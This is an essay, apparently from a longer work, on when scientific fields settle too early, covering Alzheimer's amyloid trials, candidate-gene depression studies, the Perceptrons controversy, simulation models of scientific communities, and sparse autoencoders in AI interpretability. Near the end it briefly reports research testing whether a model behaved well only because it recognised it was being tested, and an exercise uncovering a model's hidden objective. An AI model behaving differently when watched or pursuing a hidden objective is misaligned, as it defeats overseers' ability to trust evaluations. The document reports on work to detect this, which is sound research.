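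The paper mattered more to a narrower line of research on small, soluble clusters of β amyloid. According to Piller, annual federal funding for that work rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. Other laboratories had already reported that such clusters were toxic, so Lesné's paper can't account for all of the increase. By 2022, about 2,300 articles had cited the paper. Several laboratories had looked for Aβ*56 without success, but few had published their failures. As with the β amyloid claim about muscle disease that Greenberg traced, the citation count was a poor guide to how many people had confirmed the result.

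### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two antibodies eventually removed most of the plaque and slowed the disease slightly. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck and colleagues, 2023) and *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims and colleagues, 2023) report the main results. Both teams randomly assigned people with mild symptoms and confirmed amyloid to the drug or a placebo, and measured decline with the CDR-SB, an 18-point rating of memory and everyday functioning on which higher scores are worse.

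| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Treatment | A drip every two weeks for 18 months | A drip every four weeks for up to 72 weeks, stopping if the plaques cleared |
| Difference in decline on the CDR-SB | 0.45 points (0.23 to 0.67) | 0.67 points (0.40 to 0.95) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

The donanemab difference is for 1,182 participants with low or medium tau levels, who were expected to benefit most. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but Sims and colleagues reported three deaths in the donanemab group that investigators linked to treatment. Doctors have also reported deaths among people who kept taking lecanemab after its trial.

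People on placebo in the lecanemab trial worsened by 1.66 points over 18 months. At that rate, a difference of 0.45 points is about five months of decline.

Chance is unlikely to explain either result, since both ranges are far from zero. Bias is a more plausible explanation, because patients and doctors may have guessed who was receiving the drug from swelling and reactions to the drip, and the CDR-SB depends on interviews. If the whole lecanemab effect came from biased ratings of the 12.6% with swelling, those ratings would have had to be too favourable by an average of 3.6 points, more than twice the usual decline. About 26% had reactions to the drip. Even if none of them also had swelling, ratings for the combined 39% would have had to be too favourable by an average of about 1.2 points. Guessing probably explains some of the effect but not all.

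Results from other antibodies help show whether patients benefit when plaque is removed. Brain scans measure plaque in centiloids, where 0 is typical of a healthy young adult and 100 of someone with Alzheimer's disease. The table combines the scan results that Santos and da Silva collected with clinical results for high-dose aducanumab (Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, 2022) and gantenerumab (Bateman and colleagues, 2023).

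| Trial | Plaque removed, compared with placebo (centiloids) | Decline avoided (CDR-SB points) |
|---|---|---|
| Donanemab | 88 | 0.67 |
| Gantenerumab, first trial | 66 | 0.31 |
| Aducanumab, first trial | 64 | 0.39 |
| Lecanemab | 59 | 0.45 |
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 56 | 0.19 |
| Aducanumab, second trial | 54 | −0.03 |

Patients tended to do better in trials where the drug removed more plaque, but the relationship is loose. Gantenerumab removed about as much as lecanemab and helped less, although its trials lasted longer. The clinical figures have margins of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points, so chance could account for much of the scatter. Santos and da Silva also cite a statistical analysis of several trials that estimated a benefit of about 0.06 points per 10 centiloids removed. That would mean removing plaque does help, but only slightly over the length of the trials.

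### The Cochrane review and its critics

In April 2026 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, an analysis of 17 trials of seven antibodies with 20,342 participants. The review calls the effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia after 18 months trivial. The reviewers estimated that 119 in 1,000 treated people had brain swelling, compared with 12 in 1,000 on placebo. They concluded that removing amyloid did not seem to be associated with meaningful benefits and that future research should focus on other mechanisms.

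Edo Richard, one of the reviewers, told reporters that the results refuted the idea that removing amyloid would benefit patients (PhillyVoice, *Alzheimer's drugs have no meaningful effect, new analysis says*, 2026). Maria Carrillo of the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, disagreed and called the slowing in the trials clinically meaningful.

The main objection is that the reviewers averaged unlike drugs. Santos and da Silva classify four of the seven antibodies as removing plaque incompletely or not at all, so the average can't show what happens when plaque is removed. Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, make the same criticism on behalf of European specialists in nuclear medicine. The Cochrane reviewers replied that they had also analysed each antibody separately, and that even the approved ones fell below the accepted thresholds for a meaningful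 benefit. Several signatories of the letter have taken fees from the drugs' makers, while the reviewers declare no commercial interests, but the objection to averaging is logically correct regardless of who makes it.

The reply is fair about whether patients should take the drugs. Researchers have put the smallest important difference on the CDR-SB at about 1 point for people with mild impairment and 2 points for people with mild dementia. But these thresholds are too demanding as a test of the amyloid hypothesis. People on placebo in the lecanemab trial declined by only 1.66 points, so a drug would have had to prevent 60% of that decline to reach the 1-point threshold, and make people better than they were at the start to reach the 2-point threshold.

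Longer treatment might produce larger benefits. People who began lecanemab or donanemab at the start of the trials were about 30% less likely to get worse over three years than those who switched from placebo later. However, Santos and da Silva note that these were the makers' own exploratory analyses, and that decline within the treated groups did not slow. Two trials of treatment before symptoms begin, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 and AHEAD 3-45, had not reported results by September 2026. The closest available evidence comes from a small study of gantenerumab in people with inherited mutations. Bateman and colleagues (2025) estimated that the drug roughly halved the risk of decline in the 22 participants without symptoms who had taken it longest, but the comparison group included people from outside the trial, and the difference could have been due to chance.

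### Regulators disagree

The FDA fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. The European Medicines Agency at first rejected both, then authorised them for people with no more than one copy of APOE4, who are less likely to develop brain swelling from the drugs.

Health services that have to pay for the drugs have been harder to convince. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, rejected both lecanemab and donanemab in June 2025. It accepted that they delay the move from mild to moderate disease by four to six months but judged this benefit too small to justify the cost. Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reports that the makers won their appeals in March 2026. NICE's committees then met for a fourth time, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with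 NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* reports that the makers were still negotiating.

Spain refused to pay for either drug in July 2026. According to Infobae's *Los medicamentos contra el alzhéimer que rechazó Sanidad* (2026), the government considered the benefits very limited for the price. Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026) reports that the government dismissed the makers' objections in October. Lassen's *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke medicin mod Alzheimers* (2026) reports that in November the Danish Medicines Council declined to recommend a new Alzheimer's medicine because of the risk of serious side effects.

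NICE could fully accept the amyloid hypothesis and still find five months of benefit too expensive, so a refusal to pay does not show that the hypothesis is false.

### A better claim than agenda

Some researchers think lecanemab and donanemab have partly vindicated the amyloid hypothesis. Others think the field was wrong to concentrate on it. Both can be right, because a hypothesis can be partly correct without justifying a field's concentration on it.

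The trials support the claim that amyloid contributes to the disease, because removing a harmless by-product should have made no difference. They give much less support to the stronger claim that amyloid drives the disease throughout, since patients kept declining after most of their plaque had gone. Supporters can answer that amyloid starts a process that later continues without it, and the trials of treatment before symptoms will test this.

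Those results, a modest success after thirty years, cannot justify the field's concentration on amyloid in hindsight. In 2005 researchers had good reason to make amyloid their main target, but no good reason to expect a single target to be enough. They had not tested most of the other explanations, so the concentration was premature. A complete failure, though, would not have shown that it was unreasonable to start with amyloid.

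The Cochrane reviewers' advice to study other mechanisms also concerns what the field should research next, and it doesn't follow from their results alone. A small effect from late treatment is no reason to stop studying early treatment. But the advice seems sensible, because amyloid research has had far more funding than work on the alternatives, and researchers will probably learn more from the next trial of a neglected idea than from another amyloid trial.

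Alzheimer's research has already widened. ADDF's *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026) says that nearly 75% of the 158 drugs now in trials target something other than amyloid and tau, though the ADDF is a charity that funds such drugs. Early results are mixed. BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026) reports that Biogen's diranersen, which reduces tau, missed its trial's main goal because higher doses did not work better. The 60 patients on the lowest dose declined 38% less over two years than those on placebo. Volpe's *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (2026) gives this difference as 1.09 points on the CDR-SB, which is larger than the effect of either approved antibody but was not statistically significant. AriBio's AR1001, a pill that acts on a different enzyme, failed across all 1,535 patients in its trial but slowed decline by 31% among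 the 604 who took no other Alzheimer's treatment. A new amyloid drug, PRI-002, also missed its main goal.

An outsider in 2008 could have seen several warning signs. Vaccinated patients had lost their plaques but still died with dementia, many healthy people had plaques, and companies were starting large trials without checking that their drugs removed plaques. They would also have seen strong evidence from several genes for the amyloid hypothesis. A single score for the field's trustworthiness would have been misleading, because the evidence for the hypothesis was good but the search for alternatives was poor.

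### Candidate genes for depression

Psychiatrists looking for the genes behind depression had weak grounds for concentrating on candidate genes. In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene because its biology seems relevant and test whether one version of it is more common in people with the illness. Many picked SLC6A4, which helps nerve cells reabsorb serotonin, because common antidepressants block that process. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that, among 847 young adults in New Zealand, those with a short version of a stretch of DNA near this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of papers on the gene followed, and many seemed to support a link with depression.

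*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression* (Border et al., 2019) tested the idea on a far larger scale. Border and colleagues examined the 18 genes studied most often in connection with depression, including SLC6A4, BDNF, COMT and HTR2A, in samples ranging from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They preregistered their analyses, and used several definitions of depression and several kinds of hardship, such as childhood abuse and poverty.

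In 2019, Border and colleagues found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with hardship. As a group, the 18 candidate genes they studied were no more strongly associated with depression than genes chosen at random. Depression does run in families partly for genetic reasons. Also in 2019, Howard and colleagues used data from about 800,000 people to link 102 variants to depression, each with a tiny effect.

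Defenders of the older studies objected that large surveys measure depression and stress crudely, often with a few questions about the distant past. That is a reasonable worry about any one negative result, but Border and colleagues calculated that measurement error was unlikely to hide effects as large as the earlier papers had reported.

### How hundreds of papers came to agree

The early studies were far too small. Suppose a variant carried by 40% of chromosomes raises the odds of depression by 5%, a fairly large effect by current standards. A study with 500 patients and 500 healthy people has only about an 8% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 14,000 of each. The small study can reach significance only if it finds that the variant raises the odds by at least 20%, so any significant result must exaggerate the effect about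 fourfold.

Selective publication can then create agreement on an effect that does not exist. Suppose 400 teams study a gene that has no effect, and each tries ten separate analyses, for instance using different definitions of stress or testing men and women separately. With a 5% chance of a false positive in each analysis, about 40% of the teams, or 160, will get at least one. If all of those teams publish, but only one in ten of the others does, the literature will contain 160 positive papers and 24 negative ones.

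The teams in this example share no data, equipment or members, and their errors are independent before publication. Their published results are dependent because they all pass through the same filter. Someone who checked only whether the studies came from different laboratories would wrongly count 160 confirmations.

Real studies show signs of this filter. Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed 103 studies of how genes and environment combine in psychiatric illness. Among first reports of an effect, 96% were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The positive replications also tended to have smaller samples than the negative ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the effects were real.

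Geneticists had clear warnings even before Caspi's 2003 paper. Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002) had looked at 166 reported links between common gene variants and diseases, each studied at least three times, and found that only six had held up consistently. In 2009 Risch and colleagues combined 14 studies of Caspi's result and found that the gene had no effect, with or without stress. Others then combined a wider and looser set of studies and found support for it again. In 2019 Border and colleagues showed that a large part of psychiatry had been agreeing about effects that did not exist, though many geneticists had already given up on candidate genes by then.

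### *Perceptrons*

Researchers drew too broad a conclusion from a correct mathematical result about neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built one called the perceptron, which could learn to sort simple patterns. He made extravagant predictions about what its successors would do.

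In the simplest perceptron, each detector in a first layer examines part of an image. A final unit multiplies each detector's output by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed such machines in *Perceptrons* (1969). They proved, for example, that a perceptron can't determine whether the number of black points in an image is odd unless at least one detector covers the whole image. They also proved that determining whether a figure is all in one piece requires some detectors to cover more points as the image grows.

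The smallest case of the first result has two points, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 if black and 0 if white. The final unit should say yes when exactly one is black. If it adds w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and says yes when the sum exceeds t, then

neither black, so no: 0 ≤ t

only the first black, so yes: w₁ > t

only the second black, so yes: w₂ > t

both black, so no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights will work.

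A network with an extra layer can detect whether exactly one of two points is black. One unit fires if at least one point is black, another fires if both are, and the final unit fires if the first does and the second does not. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they lacked a good way for a network to learn the weights in its middle layers. Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but described the question as an important one for research. Many people later remembered their book as a proof that neural networks were a dead end.

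### How the controversy closed

Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He argues that Minsky and Papert's book did not end the research by itself. Rosenblatt and others had known about the limits of simple perceptrons for years, and some leading groups had already moved to other problems after failing to train networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert's results had also circulated before publication.

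Meanwhile, Minsky and other researchers who programmed computers to manipulate symbols were becoming established. The US Defense Department's research agency gave most of its money for artificial intelligence to a few centres that favoured this approach. Olazaran thinks that the story that neural networks had been decisively refuted helped to justify that choice afterwards. Neural networks lost their best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

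A few people carried on, among them Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to calculate how each weight should change. Networks trained this way solved the two-point problem and larger versions of it. Interest revived, then faded again in the 1990s. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Interest then returned for good, and neural networks now dominate artificial intelligence.

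The network of 2012 needed computers and collections of images that nobody had in 1975, so the field did not lose a full forty years to neglect. Neglect more plausibly delayed the learning method, backpropagation. Paul Werbos described how to apply it to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone noticed. More researchers might have saved about ten years.

The agreement that simple perceptrons have these limits was warranted, since anyone could check the proofs. Giving most of the money to symbolic programs was also defensible, because they were producing better results. But abandoning networks with more layers was premature. A reader in 1969 could have seen that the pessimism extended to all neural networks although the theorems covered only one kind, and that Minsky and Papert called the wider conclusion a judgment. The reader could also have noticed that some of the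 judges competed with neural network researchers for the same funds, although Rosenblatt's exaggerations had given people honest reasons for doubt.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Like the Manhattan Project and the other successes, these three cases are well known because of how they turned out. A list of failures leaves out the fields that concentrated on one idea, ignored its critics and were right, as well as those whose errors have not yet been discovered.

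This makes the warning signs look more reliable than they are. For instance, neglected rivals often complain in sound fields too. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg complained that he had lost his funding for denying that HIV causes AIDS. He had lost a major grant, but he was wrong about HIV. To judge how much weight to give such complaints, we need to know how often they occur when the majority is right.

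Suppose that 10 of 100 concentrated programmes mislead their fields, and that neglected rivals complain in 9 of those 10 and in 45 of the other 90. A complaint then raises the probability that a programme is misleading its field from 10% to about 17%, because 9 of the 54 programmes with complaints are misleading. Someone who studied only the 10 failures would find complaints in nearly all of them and might mistake complaints for an excellent warning sign.

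Hindsight also affects what counts as a sign of premature consensus. After a theory fails, its supporters' adjustments look like excuses, whereas the astronomers who proposed an unseen planet to save Newton's theory look clever because Neptune was there. The amyloid case is a partial exception, since its critics objected long before the trial results were known, and the outcome is still uncertain.

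Hirschhorn and colleagues largely avoided choosing cases by their outcome, because they included every reported gene link with enough studies, whatever the studies had found. Nobody seems to have done the same for research agendas. One could take the largest research programmes in a funding agency's records for 1990, ask people who don't know the outcomes to score each for warning signs, and then compare the scores with what happened. Until someone does, these three cases can show how concentration misleads a field, but not how often.

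## What can a young field go by before it has a record of results?

Doctors judging the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1994 could look back on decades of work. Researchers in a field that is five years old have to choose a direction with almost no results, and the four markers give them little help:

- Independent lines of evidence: the field may have only one or two methods, so most of its results share their errors.
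- Successful predictions: nobody has had time to test many.
- Exhausted alternatives: a few people have searched for a few years, and a short search misses most of what there is to find.
- No sufficient social cause: the members often trained with the same people and depend on the same funders, so a possible social cause is nearly always present.

The absence of a marker is also weak evidence at this stage. Suppose that, three years after starting, 90% of sound research programmes and 97% of unsound ones have made no successful novel prediction. The likelihood ratio for having made none is then 0.93, which hardly counts against a programme. If the figures after twenty years are 30% and 90%, the ratio is 0.33, which counts against it more strongly.

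Research on AI safety shows how close-knit a new field can be. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who wrote papers together at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety researchers. They also describe the field as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and treats the risk of human extinction as a priority. These findings don't show that safety researchers are wrong. Specialists everywhere mostly write with each other, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers in the sample had published on both AI safety and AI ethics. But before treating agreement among safety researchers as strong evidence, an outsider would need to ask whether their shared background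 had produced it.

Agreement in a young field is mostly about what to study, so it is weak evidence of what is true. Researchers therefore have to decide how long to keep several approaches going before they settle on one. Philosophers call this period transient diversity and have mostly studied it with computer simulations.

### Zollman's model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked whether scientists can be too well informed about each other's results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe his 2007 model, which works like this:

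1. A group of agents can use method A or method B. They know that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but for all they know the figure could be 0.5 − ε.
2. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, and uses B if that belief is above 50%.
3. In each round, every agent tries its chosen method n times.
4. The agents update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the agents they are linked to.
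5. The rounds continue until everyone uses A or everyone is almost certain that B is better.

The agents learn nothing about B by trying A, so once they have all moved to A, nobody is collecting the evidence that could bring them back to B.

If agents see s successes in m trials of B, the likelihood ratio in favour of B being better is

[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)]^(2s − m)

Zollman set ε at 0.001 and n at 1,000. If ten agents all try B and see everyone's results, they should expect about 5,010 successes in 10,000 trials, but in roughly one round in 40 they will get 4,910 or fewer. A result of 4,910 has a likelihood ratio of 0.49, so every agent who was less than 67% confident in B will drop it at the same time. If the agents are instead linked in a ring, each sees only its own results and those of two neighbours. Unlucky results seldom affect every part of the ring equally, so somebody usually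 keeps testing B.

In a replication with ten agents, the group settled on the better method about 89% of the time when every agent was linked to every other, and 97% of the time when the agents were linked in a ring, though the ring took longer.

Limiting communication is only one way to preserve diversity. Zollman showed in 2010 that agents who start with extreme beliefs, and so change their minds slowly, also do better as a group. But diversity helped only if it was temporary, and when he combined extreme beliefs with limited communication, the agents never came to agree.

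Zollman uses Palmer's 1954 paper on ulcers as an example of a misleading result that spread too widely, but by the time it was published, researchers had already largely dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers.

### Only when the problem is hard

Rosenstock and her colleagues reran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappears. With ten agents and 1,000 trials a round, the advantage was less than two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and they could not detect it at 52.5% or above. Larger groups also had less to gain from the ring. With 100 agents, the fully linked group chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring chose correctly every time but took 1,977 rounds.

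The benefit of fewer links was largest when the community was small, when each round produced little data and when the two methods were nearly equally good. At least the first two conditions sound a lot like a young field, but Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities resemble which settings of such simplified models.

They also point out that it would be odd to share less data just when data are scarce. Scientists could avoid settling too early by sharing all their data but demanding more evidence before they drop a method, or by having some people continue with the less promising one. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the method they think is worse. When they do this often enough, the fully linked group does better than the ring.

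The advice to isolate researchers from each other is therefore fragile, but the need for some transient diversity held in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. People who cite this work do not always distinguish these claims. Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that teams of varied AI systems would make better discoveries than a single powerful one, partly because tightly connected groups settle too early. They cite Zollman's papers for this point, but also other work on networks and groupthink, so the limits of his result weaken only part of their case.

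### Acting against one's own beliefs

Zollman's agents care only about success, but real scientists also care what their colleagues think. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave the agents a preference for doing what their neighbours did in the last round. An agent now values method A at

k × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B) + expected success rate of A

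and values B in the same way. Suppose k is 0.1, and an agent correctly believes that B succeeds 55% of the time and A 50%. If four of its five neighbours use A, then A is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 to it, and B is worth −0.3 + 0.55 = 0.25. The agent uses A even though it knows that B is better.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten agents with randomly drawn links. When k, the strength of conformity, was close to zero, the whole group ended up using the better method 96% of the time. When k was 0.1, this fell to 55%, little better than chance. When k was 0.5, groups found the best of three methods 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

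These figures describe severe pressure to conform, since at k = 0.1 a majority of one neighbour counts four times as much as the real difference between the methods. Conformity also did less harm when one method was clearly better. Zollman has described a model in which conformity helps, because each agent starts with a private clue that is probably right and copying the majority pools the clues. Members of a young field may have few good clues to pool, so they may not get this benefit.

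When k was 1, all the agents used the same method in 99% of the simulations, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. An outsider who inferred the agents' beliefs from their work would usually have been wrong about some of them.

### Copying whatever seems to work

Scientists also copy methods because they look successful, which seems more sensible than copying them because they are popular. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) tested this in 2,301 simulations. Their artificial world has three to eight variables, with patches of real pattern surrounded by noise. Between 20 and 200 simulated scientists sample it, and each trains a small neural network on the samples as its theory. Scientists whose theories fit the data badly tend to copy parts of other scientists' networks. A setting called success bias controls how strongly they prefer to copy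 theories that appear to fit best.

Louis and Dubova could compare how good a theory seemed, judged by the data the scientists had collected, with how well it predicted new points from the artificial world. The theories nearly always seemed better than they were, even when nobody copied anyone, and the gap grew with the number of variables.

Success bias widened the gap between apparent and real performance, correlating with slightly better apparent performance (0.17) and, on average, very slightly worse real performance (−0.05). The average effect on real performance was small because the worst quarter of theories improved (0.36), as scientists abandoned their bad ideas, while the best quarter got worse (−0.57). When success bias was high, scientists working on the same part of the world also made much more similar predictions, so fewer of them were exploring alternatives that might have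 beaten the current favourite.

In a further experiment, a program optimised the community's habits to make theories look as successful as possible. This led to strong success bias and the most complicated theories allowed, and the theories' actual performance got worse.

The simulated scientists judge each theory partly on the data they used to train it, which makes complicated theories look better than they are. Real scientists can set data aside for testing, and a field that did so would presumably have a smaller gap. The result therefore applies best to fields that have no separate test, or whose test measures something other than what researchers care about.

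### Should AI alignment agree on its foundations?

AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people want, is a young field whose members have argued about this problem openly. They disagree about which problems to solve and what counts as a solution, and they often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who described in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) how a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared achievement that gives researchers an answer to both questions.

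Some alignment researchers want deliberate work on the field's foundations. They reason that in ordinary sciences, experiments eventually settle disagreements because rival theories predict different results. But many alignment proposals concern AI systems more capable than any that exist, and researchers disagree about how much tests on present systems reveal about future ones. Someone could therefore make steady progress within an agenda for years without learning whether its basic assumptions are true. These researchers suggest that people write down their agendas' assumptions and invite others to challenge them, which would not require everyone to work on the same thing.

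Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, warned against fixing a single paradigm. He considered two ways of doing it. The field could organise itself around one basic concept, such as agency, and hope that understanding it would make the solution obvious. This might take decades, and a field's early concepts have often turned out not to suit its later questions. Or the field could fix a precise statement of the problem now, which would allow rapid progress, but possibly towards the wrong goal. Shimi preferred to divide the task of making AI systems well-behaved into three questions: which systems people will build, what "well-behaved" means, and how to achieve it given some answer to the first two. Several paradigms could then coexist for each question.

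Another reply is that discussion can't produce a paradigm. The researcher John Wentworth advised people in the field to put a lot of effort into explaining how they see the problem. A critic pointed out that, for Kuhn, a field adopts a paradigm because it solves a few problems that the whole field considers urgent. Researchers should therefore find out which problems the other camps care about and solve one of them with their own methods. A solution that impresses people who expected it to fail is much better evidence than a well-explained point of view.

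The critic seems right about how a field should come to accept an approach, and one advantage of the advice is that rivals can judge the outcome. But it works only where the camps agree on what would count as a solution. If one camp thinks a success with today's systems shows nothing about tomorrow's, no such success will persuade it. Writing down assumptions is useful there, because it at least identifies the disagreement that leads that camp to dismiss the evidence. A field can follow the critic's advice and write down its assumptions before choosing one approach, so both are compatible with Shimi's warning.

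### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI systems, have already been through one episode of agreement and doubt. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each number is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so it stores each concept as a combination of many numbers.

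A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller neural network that tries to separate the concepts. In its basic form it takes the activations x and computes

features: f = max(0, Wx + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how severely. There might be 4,000 activations and 60,000 features, with only about 50 of the features above zero for any given word. Researchers then look at the texts that switch a feature on and try to name what those texts have in common.

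Sparse autoencoders spread quickly after researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, published readable features from a small model in 2023. In 2024 the researchers found millions of features in one of the company's commercial models. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 the same year. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and study their basic science.

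Several things probably encouraged this. The method had a plausible theory, needed no labelled data, and gave results that anyone could look at. Researchers could also steadily improve its score, which was the accuracy of the reconstruction for a given number of active features. However, they had no list of the model's true concepts to compare the features with, and before 2025 they had little evidence about practical use. A few studies found that the features helped with some task, but each examined a single example, and some compared the method with weak alternatives.

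### The test against simpler methods

The obvious simple alternative is a linear probe. It learns one weight for each activation from examples that people have labelled as, say, harmful or harmless, and classifies a new example as harmful if the weighted sum is high enough. Training takes minutes and little compute.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did worse than linear probes. The team announced it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment".

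Kantamneni and Engels (2025) made a broader comparison, choosing conditions where features that match human concepts ought to help: few examples, one category much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Classifiers using the features did not consistently beat simple baselines in any of these conditions. The features seemed useful for spotting misleading correlations and faulty datasets, but the researchers then got similar results without them.

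*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a recurring pattern. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would look promising, then the researchers would search hard for a strong baseline and the improvement would vanish. They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also suspect that a better reconstruction score does not mean better performance on useful tasks. This closely resembles the gap between apparent and real success in Louis and Dubova's simulations.

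The two sets of results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But the shared authors are less of a concern than usual here, because DeepMind's team had put a lot of work into the method and had good reason to hope it would do well.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders object, with good reason, to the choice of task. A linear probe can find only what someone already knows to look for and has labelled, while a sparse autoencoder may turn up something nobody thought of. Anthropic tested something like this by having teams try to discover a model's hidden objective. The autoencoder's features helped, but searching the training data for passages with related meanings also worked well. This shows that a method for discovery needs a baseline too, though it doesn't refute the objection. Other defenders blame the current versions for reconstructing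 activations imperfectly and hope that better ones will do better.

Developers kept using the method. Anthropic used such features in late 2025 to check whether its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, and DeepMind released a new collection of sparse autoencoders that December. Researchers are still asking whether the features that are easiest to interpret are also the most useful. As of late 2026, sparse autoencoders are probably best described as a tool for exploration whose advantage over tools that take less compute is still unproven.

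The enthusiasm of 2024 was a reasonable bet, but it went beyond the evidence that the method was useful. The correction took less than two years, far less than in the ulcer or amyloid cases, mainly because a probe takes so little compute that anybody could run the comparison. It would be wrong to conclude that interpretability research in general has failed, just as it was wrong for readers of *Perceptrons* to extend its results to all neural networks.

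### What to check now

Comparison with a simple baseline has the most direct support, because it changed the plans of a young field. The baseline should get as much effort as the favoured method, because a team that spends a year improving its own method and an afternoon on the baseline will usually find that its own method performs better.

The other checks below are inferences from simulations or from older fields. Nobody seems to have tested whether young fields that adopt them do better.

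Researchers in a young field can state in advance what results would make them stop. Suppose a good method would beat the best baseline on 20% of practical tasks, and a poor one would do so by luck on 2%. If researchers try a method on ten separate tasks and it beats the baseline on none, the chance of that result is about 11% for a good method and 82% for a poor one. Someone who first thought the method equally likely to be good or poor should now give it about a 12% chance of being good. Agreeing on the ten tasks beforehand matters because, after ten failures, it is easy to think of an eleventh that would have been fairer. Amyloid researchers had no such agreement, and they argued after each failed trial about whether it counted.

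When a field stops pursuing a method, most of the people working on it should move to other work, but a few should stay. In Zollman's model, a mistaken choice becomes permanent once nobody collects evidence on the abandoned method. A funder could support one or two groups on each serious rival for a small part of what the main agenda costs, and ask them to share everything they find.

Researchers can also keep the score they optimise separate from the test they care about. Reconstruction accuracy was a convenient target for sparse autoencoders, but researchers needed a separate task to see how little the improvements mattered. Ideally, someone from a rival camp would choose the task, since they have no reason to pick one that suits the method.

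Finally, a field can run an anonymous survey of what its members believe as well as what they work on. If 90% of them use a method and only 40% expect it to succeed, newcomers and funders ought to know. The survey would reveal doubts that people may be keeping to themselves because everyone around them seems convinced, though it would not show who is right.
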